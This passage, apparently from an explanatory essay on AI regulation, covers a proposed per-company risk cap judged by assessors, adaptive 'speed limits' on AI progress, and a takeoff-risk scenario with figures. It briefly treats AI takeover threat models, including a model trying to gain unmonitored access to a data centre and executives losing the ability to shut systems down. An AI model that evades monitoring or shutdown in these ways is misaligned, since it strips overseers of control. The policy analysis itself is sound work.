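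The AI Futures Project proposes a cap on each company's risk. The government would compare a weighted average of assessors' risk estimates with the cap. The group would base the cap on what America could achieve alone without losing its lead, tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. China's behaviour would therefore help determine the length of the delay, even if the danger stayed the same.

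It is hard to define what the assessors should estimate, because an AI takeover would probably happen in steps. By the time a billion people had died, governments might have lost the power to intervene. An earlier step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, would be a more useful definition, but the AI Futures Project expects less agreement about it. It also notes that METR's existing risk assessment contains no numerical estimates, which this system would need.

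Even without pressuring assessors, companies could satisfy them by tightly controlling current models while neglecting research that would help only with later ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its system may not reward long-term safety research enough. A separate minimum for safety compute could partly make up for this.

Assessors have to judge the danger before it appears, because nobody can reverse an AI takeover. Even a careful safety case can fail if a training run produces a much more capable model than anyone expected. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks companies might need plans for handling an unexpectedly capable model and for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. Somebody inside the company would need the authority to withdraw the model immediately.

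*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that doesn't know how a developer learns about a technology's dangers. The developer can learn by scaling the technology up, which may irreversibly release something harmful, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in a given time that the regulator can change as it learns, gives the best worst-case guarantee in their model.

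An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a related result for adaptive quotas, which cap how far developers can take the technology instead of how fast. A quota stops progress at a definite point, but a developer well below the cap could still make a sudden jump, which a speed limit prevents.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that their speed limit is the only robust policy that regulators can carry out without committing in advance, because they never have a reason to depart from it. If regulators instead promised to delay AI for 24 months and learned after a year that the risk was only 10 percent, they would want to break the promise, and developers who expected this might prepare to race.

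Their model is about technology in general, so a government would have to decide what to measure. A limit on a capability index would track the danger most closely, but today's scores are too imprecise to show whether a company has broken a monthly limit. Compute is easier to measure, but a company could get around a compute limit by finding more efficient methods. Companies could also hide internal models from either measurement, so auditors would need access to those models.

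A speed limit handles late warnings better than a trigger does, because it restricts how far AI can advance before the warning arrives. Suppose a regulator in Gan's scenario allowed the lab to cover at most one eighteenth of the distance from the start to the end of the takeoff per month. The limit wouldn't slow the lab until almost month 13, and the whole takeoff would last about 25 months. If a warning took three months to arrive, the lab would cover only a sixth of the distance in that time, whereas at full speed it would cover half the distance in the last three months.

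But slower progress isn't enough alone. By Gan's formulas, this limit would raise the total risk from 75 to about 88 percent if safety research kept its usual 5 percent of compute, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models. Even if all the compute freed from capability research went to safety, the risk would still be about 73 percent. The extra months would have to be combined with a more effective measure, such as a rule that makes the lab withdraw a model when a warning arrives.
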